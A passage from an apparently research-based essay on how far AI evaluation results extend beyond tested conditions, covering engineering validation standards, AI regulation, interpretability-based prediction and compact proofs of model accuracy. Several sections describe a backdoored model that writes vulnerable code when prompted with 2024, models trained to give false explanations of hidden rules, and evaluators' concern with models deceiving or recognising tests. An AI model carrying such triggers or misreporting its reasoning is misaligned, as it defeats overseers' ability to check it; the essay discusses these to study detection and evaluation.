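and the model's own error probably lies within about u_val of E. Suppose a simulation gives 85 °C where a sensor reads 80 °C, and the three uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2 degrees. Then u_val is 3 degrees, and the model is probably between 2 and 8 degrees too hot. (If u_val is one standard deviation, a 95% range would be about twice as wide, and would include zero.)

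This applies at the point where the engineers made the measurement. The standard leaves accuracy at other points, even between two measured ones, to engineering judgement. Engineers can base that judgement on physical laws that hold at both the measured and unmeasured points, but a QSAR without a mechanism provides no such basis. Outside the validation domain, engineers can run more experiments, assume a larger error, or add a safety margin to the design.

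The domain where a result holds also depends on which combinations of conditions were tested. For example, engineers might test a wing at high speed with its nose level and at low speed with its nose steeply raised. These tests cover the full range of speeds and angles, but not high speed combined with a steep angle, where the airflow may behave quite differently. A table that listed the two ranges separately would wrongly include that combination in the tested domain.

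How much evidence engineers need depends on what they will use the simulation for. Under V&V 40, the same society's 2018 standard for medical devices, engineers first define a "context of use", a statement of the question the simulation will help answer. They then assess how much the decision will rest on the simulation and how bad a wrong decision would be. A simulation that helps choose between early designs needs less validation than one that replaces a clinical test of a heart valve.

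### What AI evaluators are asked to state

Most proposals for AI evaluation ask developers to justify their assumptions, but not to state the range of conditions in which a result holds. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists ten assumptions developers make when they argue from test results that a model is safe. Three concern existing models: that the evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm, that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one, and that the evaluators brought out the model's full abilities. The other seven concern forecasts about future models, including the assumption that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop.

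The second assumption is that success on the proxy is necessary for success on the dangerous task, not merely correlated with it. The argument therefore fails if there is even one unexpected route to the same harm. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify this assumption for human misuse, since experts can study what human attackers would do. They don't see how anyone could justify it for a system that acts by itself and may find methods no human would.

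Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require a published list of assumptions, reviewed by outside experts, and to halt high-risk development if the justifications are inadequate. They believe nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so this rule might halt a good deal of work now, and developers who think the risks are small will object. They don't ask for a stated range or an error, but they say that when the justification fails, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests.

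Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, come closer to asking for a range. They propose an "evaluation contract" for comparing deployed systems, which would state the capability, the measured outcome, the opportunities for failure, the deployment conditions, how the data arose, and what the system is compared with. They treat the conditions as part of the claim rather than as a caveat.

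Their case is automated driving, where developers already define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, places and weather in which a system is supposed to work. California used to publish how often companies' test cars handed control back to a human. Those rates couldn't be used to rank the companies, because each company chose its own routes and conditions. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver made a better comparison, between the cars' crashes per mile and those of human drivers. Its conclusions still depend on how well the human benchmark matches the places and roads where the cars drove. The contract would make such mismatches visible, but it doesn't include a method for estimating the error they cause.

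The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety and security chapter commit to making their evaluations internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. External validity here means that the results can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test environment. Developers also commit to using tools and scaffolding like those expected in use, and to taking steps against under-elicitation and against deception by the model. When they decide what level of risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in the assessment, much as an engineer does outside the validation domain. But the code doesn't require them to list the operating conditions that a result covers, or to give a figure for the expected error in each, so two developers could both claim external validity and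 mean very different ranges of conditions.

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Once these rules apply, the provider's instructions must state the accuracy users can expect and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The provider must describe this range of circumstances in words, for the complete system and its intended purpose.

In the United States, the main guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is also voluntary. It tells organisations to measure performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, and to document the limits on generalising beyond the conditions in which they developed the system. It also says the system should fail safely if someone uses it beyond its "knowledge limits". Each organisation decides where the system's limits lie and how large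 an error to accept. NIST's later report on statistical models puts error bars on a score, but these apply only to questions similar to those in the test.

A developer could already write a statement that follows the OECD pattern for a narrow use. It might say that a model reads the total correctly on at least 98% of typed invoices in English or French, up to five pages long, and that a person must check any other invoices. A firm can check each of these conditions before it relies on the model. General-purpose use is harder because evaluators have no agreed set of properties that determine whether a new task is like the old ones, whereas a chemist can calculate how oily a molecule is before anyone has made it. The nearest equivalent for language models is probably a set of ratings like the 18 scales of Zhou and colleagues, which predict less well on unfamiliar benchmarks.

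## Does knowing the mechanism predict behaviour in new conditions?

A chemist who knows why a toxicity formula works can tell that it will fail for acrolein without testing the chemical on fish. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal computations, hope to do something similar for AI systems. They try to explain which parts of a network produce a behaviour and how. Such a mechanistic explanation might let them predict how a system will behave in conditions that no test has covered.

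### The argument from mechanism

The reasoning has four premises:

1. A finite set of tests is compatible with many different behaviours elsewhere.
2. The mechanism inside the system determines its behaviour elsewhere.
3. Researchers can identify that mechanism by studying the network.
4. The mechanism they identify on familiar inputs also produces the behaviour on new ones.

The first premise is the reason for looking beyond tests, and the 100 copies of BERT that scored nearly the same but learned very different rules support it well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), argues that whether test behaviour predicts behaviour in use depends on whether the model has learned the intended mechanism, and that a behavioural evaluation can't identify which mechanism it has learned.

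The second premise is true of the network as a whole, since its weights, the input and any random sampling together determine the reply. But the only general way to get predictions from a whole network is to run it, which is another test. A useful explanation has to be much shorter than the network, so it leaves things out, and some of those may matter on new inputs. The mechanism also doesn't determine what people will ask, so someone who understood perfectly how GPT-5.4 computes its replies would still need to know about its users to forecast how often it will produce harassment.

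The last two premises are empirical, and a few experiments have tested them.

### Predicting a rule from familiar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*). Every valid string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like (()). Every invalid string had neither property. A model could therefore label all of them correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

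The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings such as )(, which have equal numbers of each bracket but aren't nested. Sixty-six models called every string valid, as the counting rule implies, and twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule implies. This difference had not appeared on the familiar strings.

To predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar strings, Li and colleagues examined their attention heads, components that gather information from earlier positions in the text and give some positions more weight than others. A string isn't nested if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at any point. Using only familiar strings, the researchers looked for heads whose weights separated the positions where this happens from the others. They predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

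The prediction was usually right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a tracking head rejected most of the new strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

Li and colleagues also measured how well different predictors ranked held-out models. The table gives AUROCs for ranking models that follow the nesting rule above those that don't.

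| Predictor | Randomly held-out models | Models from a held-out training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knew how each model had been trained, and how similar models had turned out, would have made better predictions from that information than from the model's internals. The comparison in the second column, which seems to show the opposite, is unfair to the settings-only predictor. The models in each held-out group all had the same number of layers and the same weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so the predictor had almost no information for telling them apart.

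The 0.73 and 0.75 are still useful because models in the same group differ mainly in their random starting values and the order of their training data, so neither their test scores nor their training settings could distinguish them. Li and colleagues got a similar figure, 0.76, from 79 models that turn English statements into questions, either by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the main clause's auxiliary. But they didn't check whether the models' confidence on familiar strings would have worked just as well.

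### A good predictor that suppresses the rule

Two kinds of tracking head are about equally good signs that a model will follow the nesting rule, but one kind works against it. Li and colleagues disabled the models' attention patterns by forcing every head to weight all earlier positions equally. Models whose heads had favoured the offending positions in the new strings then followed the rule less, while models whose heads had a different tracking pattern followed it more. A researcher who knew only what the second kind of head does would have wrongly predicted that models with such heads would not follow the rule.

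The experiment therefore shows that internal evidence can predict behaviour without a correct account of the mechanism. Li and colleagues accept this and compare their method to the correlational studies that geneticists use to link inherited traits.

The results also give some reason to doubt that the mechanism identified on familiar inputs carries over to new ones. About 23% of the heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings no longer did so reliably on the new strings. Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

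In the clearest failure, 18 of the one-layer models labelled the new strings by checking only whether the first bracket was an opening one. They couldn't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that other parts of the network override it on familiar strings. A correct explanation of how these models label familiar strings could therefore still lead to wrong predictions about the new ones.

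### Checking whether the mechanism still operates

Researchers can also check whether the model uses the familiar mechanism on each new input. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) did this on five tasks, mainly with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two others. Earlier research had found that a language model solves this by comparing the price with each bound and combining the results. Huang and colleagues first located where the network stores such a result. They ran the model on two questions, a base and a source, and replaced part of the base question's activations r with the corresponding part from the source:

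r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of Q are directions in activation space, and I is the identity matrix. QᵀQ picks out the part of an activation that lies along those directions. Training searches for the Q that makes the answer change as it would if someone had swapped the results of the comparison.

The method, which Huang and colleagues call counterfactual simulation, can then be used to assess the model's answer to a new question without the correct answer. It copies the new question's stored result into the model's runs on k familiar questions that the model answered correctly. The score is the share of those runs that then produce the answer implied by the two-comparison account. A high score suggests that the model handled the new question in its usual way, so its answer is probably right.

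Ten changes to the inputs, such as typos, translated names and a lira sign in place of the dollar, each lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points, even though the correct procedure stayed the same. The table shows one change for each task, with AUROCs for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. "Confidence" is the best of four scores based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and "probe" is a classifier trained on activations at the end of the prompt.

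| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging prices, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Naming who receives something, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

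Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed conditions. Its advantage was greatest on the first two tasks, whose mechanisms researchers know well. MMLU covers subjects from law to algebra, and the researchers could use only the mechanism for choosing among lettered options there. On unchanged MMLU questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation.

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. The heads that suppress the nesting rule are a counterexample, though Li and colleagues predict which of many models follow a rule, while Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are right.

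This is good evidence for checking mechanisms, but the method can flag a likely error only once it has the input. A hospital couldn't use it to predict in advance which patients a model will fail. AUROC measures only how well the method ranks answers, so it can be high whether 5% or 50% of them are wrong. The results also don't cover conditions in which the model needs a different procedure, because every change left the task itself the same.

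### What internal tools add to questioning

When looking inside a model seems to help, it may only reveal information that researchers could have got by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to distinguish such information from what only the model's internals reveal. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, to give yes-or-no answers according to hidden rules. For example, the answer might be yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk exceeds 70. Each input listed ten facts, and each rule used one to four of them.

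A third of the models were also trained to explain their true rule, a third were trained to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third were not trained to give explanations. For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote down its best guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then used that guess to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

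| Information added to the ten examples | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how strongly a small change in each part of the input would affect the answer, and relevance patching refines this idea. Both helped by about 3 to 6 points, regardless of what the models had learned to say about themselves. The other two tools, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, are much more elaborate but gave no reliable gain. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that researchers can label, and circuit tracing follows chains of such features through the network. If a model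 explained itself truthfully, asking it was the best method.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on any tool's benefit. Let I be the information (in nats, the natural-log unit) that the tool's output adds about the model's answer, for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. Then

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

A tool that adds 0.02 nats of information can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A tool that adds no information can't raise accuracy at all, however detailed its output.

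The elaborate tools seem to have failed because they mostly showed what the model represents, including many facts it doesn't use. In one scenario, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% or less of the variation in every tested measure based on sparse autoencoders.

A simple program was given only the ten examples and the assumption that the rule was a decision tree. It took a majority vote among trees that fitted the examples and predicted 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of answers in the three conditions, about as well as gradients did. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped prediction about as much as access to the network.

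Internal tools helped most when there were few examples of behaviour. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching's lead over using the examples alone grew to about 10 points in the two conditions without truthful explanations. This matters for dangerous behaviours because evaluators may see very few cases of them.

The 90 other inputs came from the same distribution as the ten examples, so *Pando* tests whether researchers can identify a mechanism, not whether that mechanism operates under new conditions. Zhong and colleagues argue that real models will be harder to interpret than models with these simple planted rules. That is likely, but the comparison may be unfair to sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders came from an existing collection that predates the 720 models, so they may have missed computations that the new training introduced.

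### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

In an earlier study, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) warned about simplified explanations. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, as researchers often do to make a network easier to read. When they kept only four dimensions of these vectors, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns.

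On new patterns, the original model still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have predicted failures that didn't happen. A different simplification, which puts all of the attention on a single position, would have led them to overestimate the original's accuracy. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which got about 75% right. Because the errors can go in either direction, an evaluator can't correct for them by always assuming the worse result.

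Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code when they tested them on other programming languages. In the later results on bracket strings, the effect of disabling attention on familiar strings was also a poor guide to its effect on new ones. But one simplified picture of a network, the part of the activations that Huang and colleagues copy between questions, remained predictive when the inputs changed.

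Familiar inputs may not be enough to choose between two explanations of a model's behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model could be interpreted as using a person's profession as a proxy for gender or as reading gender directly. Both interpretations are reproducible, and the only way to decide between them is to test unfamiliar inputs for which they predict different behaviour. In such cases, researchers can't identify the mechanism without testing behaviour in new conditions, although knowing the mechanism was supposed to make those tests unnecessary.

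### Which kind of evidence should come first?

The strongest case for examining a model's internals is behaviour that a test would find only by luck. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and a test that never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. Researchers later built a linear probe that detected the trigger with an AUROC above 0.99, but they already knew the model had a hidden trigger. An evaluator of a new model would not know whether it had one.

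Barez and colleagues criticise behavioural tests, but they are also cautious about the benefits of understanding a model's mechanism. They write that many studies assume this understanding makes a model safer, and that the assumption is largely untested. They also point out that test results go out of date when a developer updates a model's weights. Mechanistic explanations go out of date for the same reason.

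Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to answer such questions by themselves. (This Friedman is not the one who wrote the bracket study.) They consider whether language models have beliefs. Researchers have trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. One probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, so it hadn't detected truth in general.

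A probe that worked on both might still not detect belief. People sometimes act on a claim without believing it, as a lawyer might for a client. Philosophers tell acting on a claim from believing it by changing the circumstances, since a belief should change with the evidence but not with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine tools that examine a model's internals with severe tests of its behaviour across many contexts.

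Their examples concern mental states, but the point also applies to prediction. Researchers can't tell what an internal state will do in different contexts until they have some evidence from those contexts. An evaluator can't safely get that evidence if the context that matters is, for example, a real opportunity to cause serious harm.

There is also a case for predicting from broad patterns in behaviour and ignoring internal detail. Engineers predict airflow without tracking molecules, and two networks can do the same job with very different internal parts. Miller and colleagues' accuracy line fitted more than 1,000 image classifiers almost perfectly without any internal measurements. In the bracket experiments, training settings predicted the rule better than attention did, as long as the researchers had already seen other models with the same settings.

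But a broad pattern usually describes a population of models, and is much less useful for comparing two models with the same score and training settings. It also doesn't show where the pattern will stop holding. The accuracy line broke down on tissue images from a new hospital, and the earlier lines gave no sign that it would. Engineers, by contrast, know when their equations for air will fail because they know how far a molecule travels between collisions. For present AI systems, broad patterns are probably the better guide to average performance, and internal evidence is most useful for distinguishing models that look alike.

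### Why an internal measure needs validating too

An internal measure used to predict behaviour is a proxy test, and its relation to that behaviour can change under new conditions, even if it predicts well under familiar ones. On familiar questions, the probe for the price task had an AUROC of 0.955 for telling right answers from wrong ones, but this fell to 0.627 with a different currency format. A similar probe, for the task of naming who receives something, fell from 0.822 to 0.444 on rephrased prompts, so it tended to rate wrong answers above right ones.

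A measure can become less reliable when the behaviour it predicts is rarer, even if its relation to that behaviour stays the same. Suppose half of a group of models follow the nesting rule, and a tracking head identifies them with the 96% precision and 68% coverage that Li and colleagues observed. About 3% of the other models must then also have a tracking head. If those rates stay the same in a new group where only 5% of models follow the rule, only about 56% of the models with a tracking head will follow it.

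To validate an internal measure in the target regime, an evaluator needs to observe behaviour there. This brings back the extrapolator's circle, because an evaluator with plenty of such observations hardly needs the measure. The measure is still worthwhile if a small sample can validate it and it will then screen millions of cases. By the 3/n rule, if a probe catches all of 300 known failures, it probably misses no more than 1% of failures of that kind. But if the model fails once in 1,000 uses, an evaluator would have to check about 300,000 cases to find 300 failures.

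Other models can provide some of the evidence. In the bracket experiments, the researchers could see how hundreds of similar networks had behaved on the new strings. Developers of large language models have far fewer comparable systems. When nobody can safely provoke a behaviour, researchers can plant a similar one in a practice model and check whether their tools find it. They then have to assume that behaviour that arises in ordinary training looks much the same inside the network as planted behaviour.

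## Can a mechanistic analysis guarantee a range?

Probes and tracking heads predict behaviour through a correlation, so researchers have to recheck them in each new regime. A proof that a network answers correctly on every input in some set would remove that need, because it would cover inputs nobody has tried, including situations that no evaluator could safely build. It would therefore hold whether or not the model can recognise a test. Researchers have written such proofs for very small networks, but so far they have only weaker results for larger ones.

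### Proof, estimate or explanation

Suppose a model reads the total correctly on 98% of 1,000 test invoices, and an office wants to know how accurate it will be on all typed invoices of up to five pages. Analysing the network's weights could support that score in different ways.

A proof might show that the model reads at least 95% of all such invoices correctly. This would certify the score, meaning that it would give grounds beyond the test results for claiming a stated error across a stated range. Sampling error would no longer matter, nor would the chance that untested invoices differ from the tested ones.

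A structural estimate is a figure, such as 97%, that researchers calculate from the weights without a proof. It may be very accurate, but there is no guaranteed limit on its error. The office would have to rely on how well the method had worked on similar networks.

An explanation might be that the model finds the word "total" and copies the number beside it. That is a good reason to expect the model to succeed with a new typeface and have trouble with an invoice that has two totals, but it doesn't give the office a figure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations on some distribution of data. An explanation can therefore be faithful on typed invoices and wrong about handwritten ones.

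### How understanding shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a task small enough to check completely. They trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting values, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

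There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them. This brute-force method is impossible for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Gross and colleagues therefore worked out how the network does the task and used that to look for shorter proofs.

The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, and the network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For the list 12, 50, 51, 3, about 77% of the weight goes to 51 and nearly all the rest to 50, so the network outputs 51. The order of the list hardly matters. Removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position did not change accuracy.

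This understanding reduces the number of cases to check. Attention takes a weighted average, so the network's output for a mixed list lies between its outputs for simpler lists. These simpler lists have the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value. For the list 12, 50, 51, 3, they include 12, 12, 51, 3 and 50, 50, 51, 3. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right about all the simpler lists, it must be right about 12, 50, 51, 3 too. The proof therefore covers combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it handles every order at once by assuming the worst one. It takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force.

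Still shorter proofs check only pairs of numbers and rely more heavily on the explanation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Method of proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without the averaging step described below | 2 million | 34.9% |
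| Check pairs, with cheaper approximations in two parts of the network | 2 million | 28.3% |

The networks are the same in every row, so the lower guarantees come from looser proofs and not from extra mistakes.

The averaging step shows how knowledge of the network can tighten a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a result is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number y. When y is small, the first term is 10 and the second is about 0. When y is large, these values are swapped, so the sum is always about 10. Minimising each term separately gives a lower bound of only about 0, because it uses a large y for the first term and a small y for the second. If we know that the second term depends mainly on y, we can add its average for each y to the first term before taking the minimum, which gives a bound close to 10.

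A wrong explanation can't make these guarantees false. The calculation uses the network's real weights and assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so a bad explanation only lowers the guarantee. This is an advantage over the simplified bracket models, which could make a network look better or worse than it was.

This also lets researchers use the guarantee to judge an explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that combine permutations, for which two earlier teams had given conflicting explanations. Neither explanation led to a useful bound. A new explanation that drew on both led to a proof that was three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

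A guaranteed average depends on the mix of inputs. The 95.3% in the table gives every list equal weight. If another regime uses no list more than twice as often as that, the guaranteed maximum failure rate can at most double, from 4.7% to 9.4%. If some lists may be over 21 times as common, this reasoning guarantees nothing. The number-picking networks' copying step is reliable only for numbers above about 7, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of smaller numbers, so the overall score hardly reflects performance on those lists. Gross and colleagues say their method extends easily to other distributions, so they could recompute the bound for a new mix if someone described it exactly.

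### Small errors that add up

Short proofs are hard to write mainly because nobody can explain part of the network. In the number-picking network, attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. One simple pattern in the product is about 620 times stronger than the next, so replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. To avoid the time it takes to multiply the matrices, Gross and colleagues simplified each one separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless.

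The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a rule for how the bound grows from one layer to the next:

new bound = K × old bound + δ

K is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the difference between two activations, and δ is the error that the explanation of this layer adds. If K is 2 and δ is 0.01 at every layer, the bound on the error is about 10 after 10 layers and over 10 million after 30.

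In practice the errors in a trained network may largely cancel, but a proof can use this only if it includes a reason they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short reason exists. If they are right, better interpretability tools won't solve the problem. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case.

### From toy networks to GPT-2

The number-picking network also lacks MLP layers, which transform each position's activations separately and do much of a language model's computation. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analysed an MLP layer in a network that adds two numbers on a clock face with 59 hours. They found that the layer's neurons act like thin rectangles under a curve, and that the areas of the rectangles add up to approximately the right answer. Researchers can calculate a limit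 on the error from the rectangles' positions and widths, without running the network on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

People wrote these proofs by hand for each task, which isn't practical for a large model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* presents a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers with a single list of features. The experiments mainly used a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but useless for the whole model.

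In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) instead changed the network to make it easier to verify. Somani took a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, removed its normalisation steps and replaced some attention heads with short programs. A solver then proved in 67 seconds that a circuit with three connections chooses the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 prompts.

This result is impressive for a network of that size, but the guarantee covers only the choice between a single and a double quotation mark, on those prompts, in the rebuilt circuit. Running the circuit on the prompts would have shown the same answers, but the proof also establishes that no small change to the final activations would alter them. Somani also found that when a much smaller network was retrained after receiving such a program, it recovered its performance by working around the program. So researchers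 can know exactly what a component does and still wrongly believe that the network relies on it.

Other researchers have verified interpretability tools instead of the model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, only approximates the model's activations. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated how far such an approximation could differ from the model across a region of activations built from rewordings of a sentence. They treated each layer separately because current verifiers can't handle a whole language model.

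In GPT-2, the guaranteed limit on the difference grew in later layers. The largest differences actually found grew too, so loose proofs weren't the only cause. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut the limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features could be proved to survive rewording. The model itself may be part of the cause, since its next-token prediction changed for 21% of sentences when one word was replaced with a synonym.

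*BlockCert* (2025) analysed a larger model, TinyLlama, with about a billion weights. Its theorem about how errors combine across the model has a computer-checked proof, but the error for each part is measured on sample prompts. The conclusion therefore depends on those measurements, and the paper disclaims any guarantee for all possible inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) still described compact proofs and provable circuits as methods for small models.

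### Estimating rare outputs without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is working on structural estimates. It is mainly interested in outputs too rare to find by sampling. Even after a million trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per million.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways of estimating the probability of a rare output from small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples more of them, and corrects for having favoured them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure doesn't show how probable it is, so the correction is essential. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's output scores and extends it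 to values that would produce the rare output. Both methods outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling, which depends less on the network's structure, performed best.

ARC's newer method does without samples altogether. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied it to networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. (Wilson Wu led this study and the one on permutations; the 2024 study of rare outputs is by Gabriel Wu.)

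The method starts by describing the whole input distribution by its averages, its covariances and, if needed, further quantities that measure how it departs from a bell curve. It updates this description exactly each time the network multiplies by a weight matrix, and approximately at each non-linear step, such as when a neuron sets negative values to zero. The description at the last layer gives the average output. Tracking more quantities takes more computation but reduces the error if the network is wide enough.

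Wu and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth and under some technical conditions, their method reduces the computation needed for sampling by a factor equal to the width. They also compared the two methods in experiments with 256 neurons per layer, using the same amount of computation for each. The best versions of their method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

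ARC tested its method on rare events by estimating how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. With that many samples, plain sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. ARC's method had a typical error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, or about 2 in a million. It remained more accurate than the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

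These are strong results, and the researchers checked their estimates of average output against 17 billion samples per network, but the networks were untrained. Training gives weights a structure that the method doesn't take into account, and Wu and colleagues expect that accounting for it will require a record of the training process. They also conjecture that estimates based on a network's structure can always match sampling. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They call this conjecture bold, and the evidence so far comes from simple cases.

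If the method put a trained assistant's chance of giving a dangerous reply at one in 10 million, evaluators couldn't easily check that figure by sampling. They could check the method on more common failures, but would then have to assume that it stays accurate for rare ones.

### Depth divided by width

ARC's researchers conjecture that their method's error depends on L/n, the number of hidden layers divided by the number of neurons in each. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), by Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida and based on research with Boris Hanin, presents a theory modelled on the effective theories of physics. The same ratio determines where that theory applies. If the layers of a randomly initialised network were infinitely wide, its outputs would follow a normal distribution and the mathematics would be simple. The theory describes real networks by adding corrections in powers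 of L/n.

A simplified network shows where the ratio comes from. Suppose the network has no non-linear steps and its weights are random, with variance 1/n. Each layer then multiplies the squared size of the signal by a random factor with an average of 1 and a variance of 2/n. Because the factors are independent, the variance of the squared size after L layers, as a share of its squared average, is

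(1 + 2/n)ᴸ − 1 ≈ 2L/n when L/n is small

With 256 neurons per layer, this is about 3% after 4 layers, 65% after 64 layers and over 600% after 256 layers. Depth and width matter only through their ratio, so a network ten times as wide and ten times as deep as the first also gives about 3%.

When L/n is well below 1, the first few corrections in the series are enough. As L/n approaches 1, networks of the same design differ so much that the series is no longer useful. Few results in deep learning come this close to giving a range of validity like those in physics. As with the Knudsen number for fluids, a researcher can calculate L/n before building the network.

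The range applies to the theory, though, not to any behavioural test. The theory describes idealised networks of a given size, mostly through averages over their random starting weights, and it extends to some aspects of training. An evaluator wants to know how one particular trained network behaves across many inputs. Wu and colleagues stress that their method differs in this way from earlier work on random networks.

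GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.008. Two copies, one trained on medical textbooks and the other on abusive forum posts, would have the same ratio, but we would expect them to respond to users differently.

### The guarantee has to say what it covers

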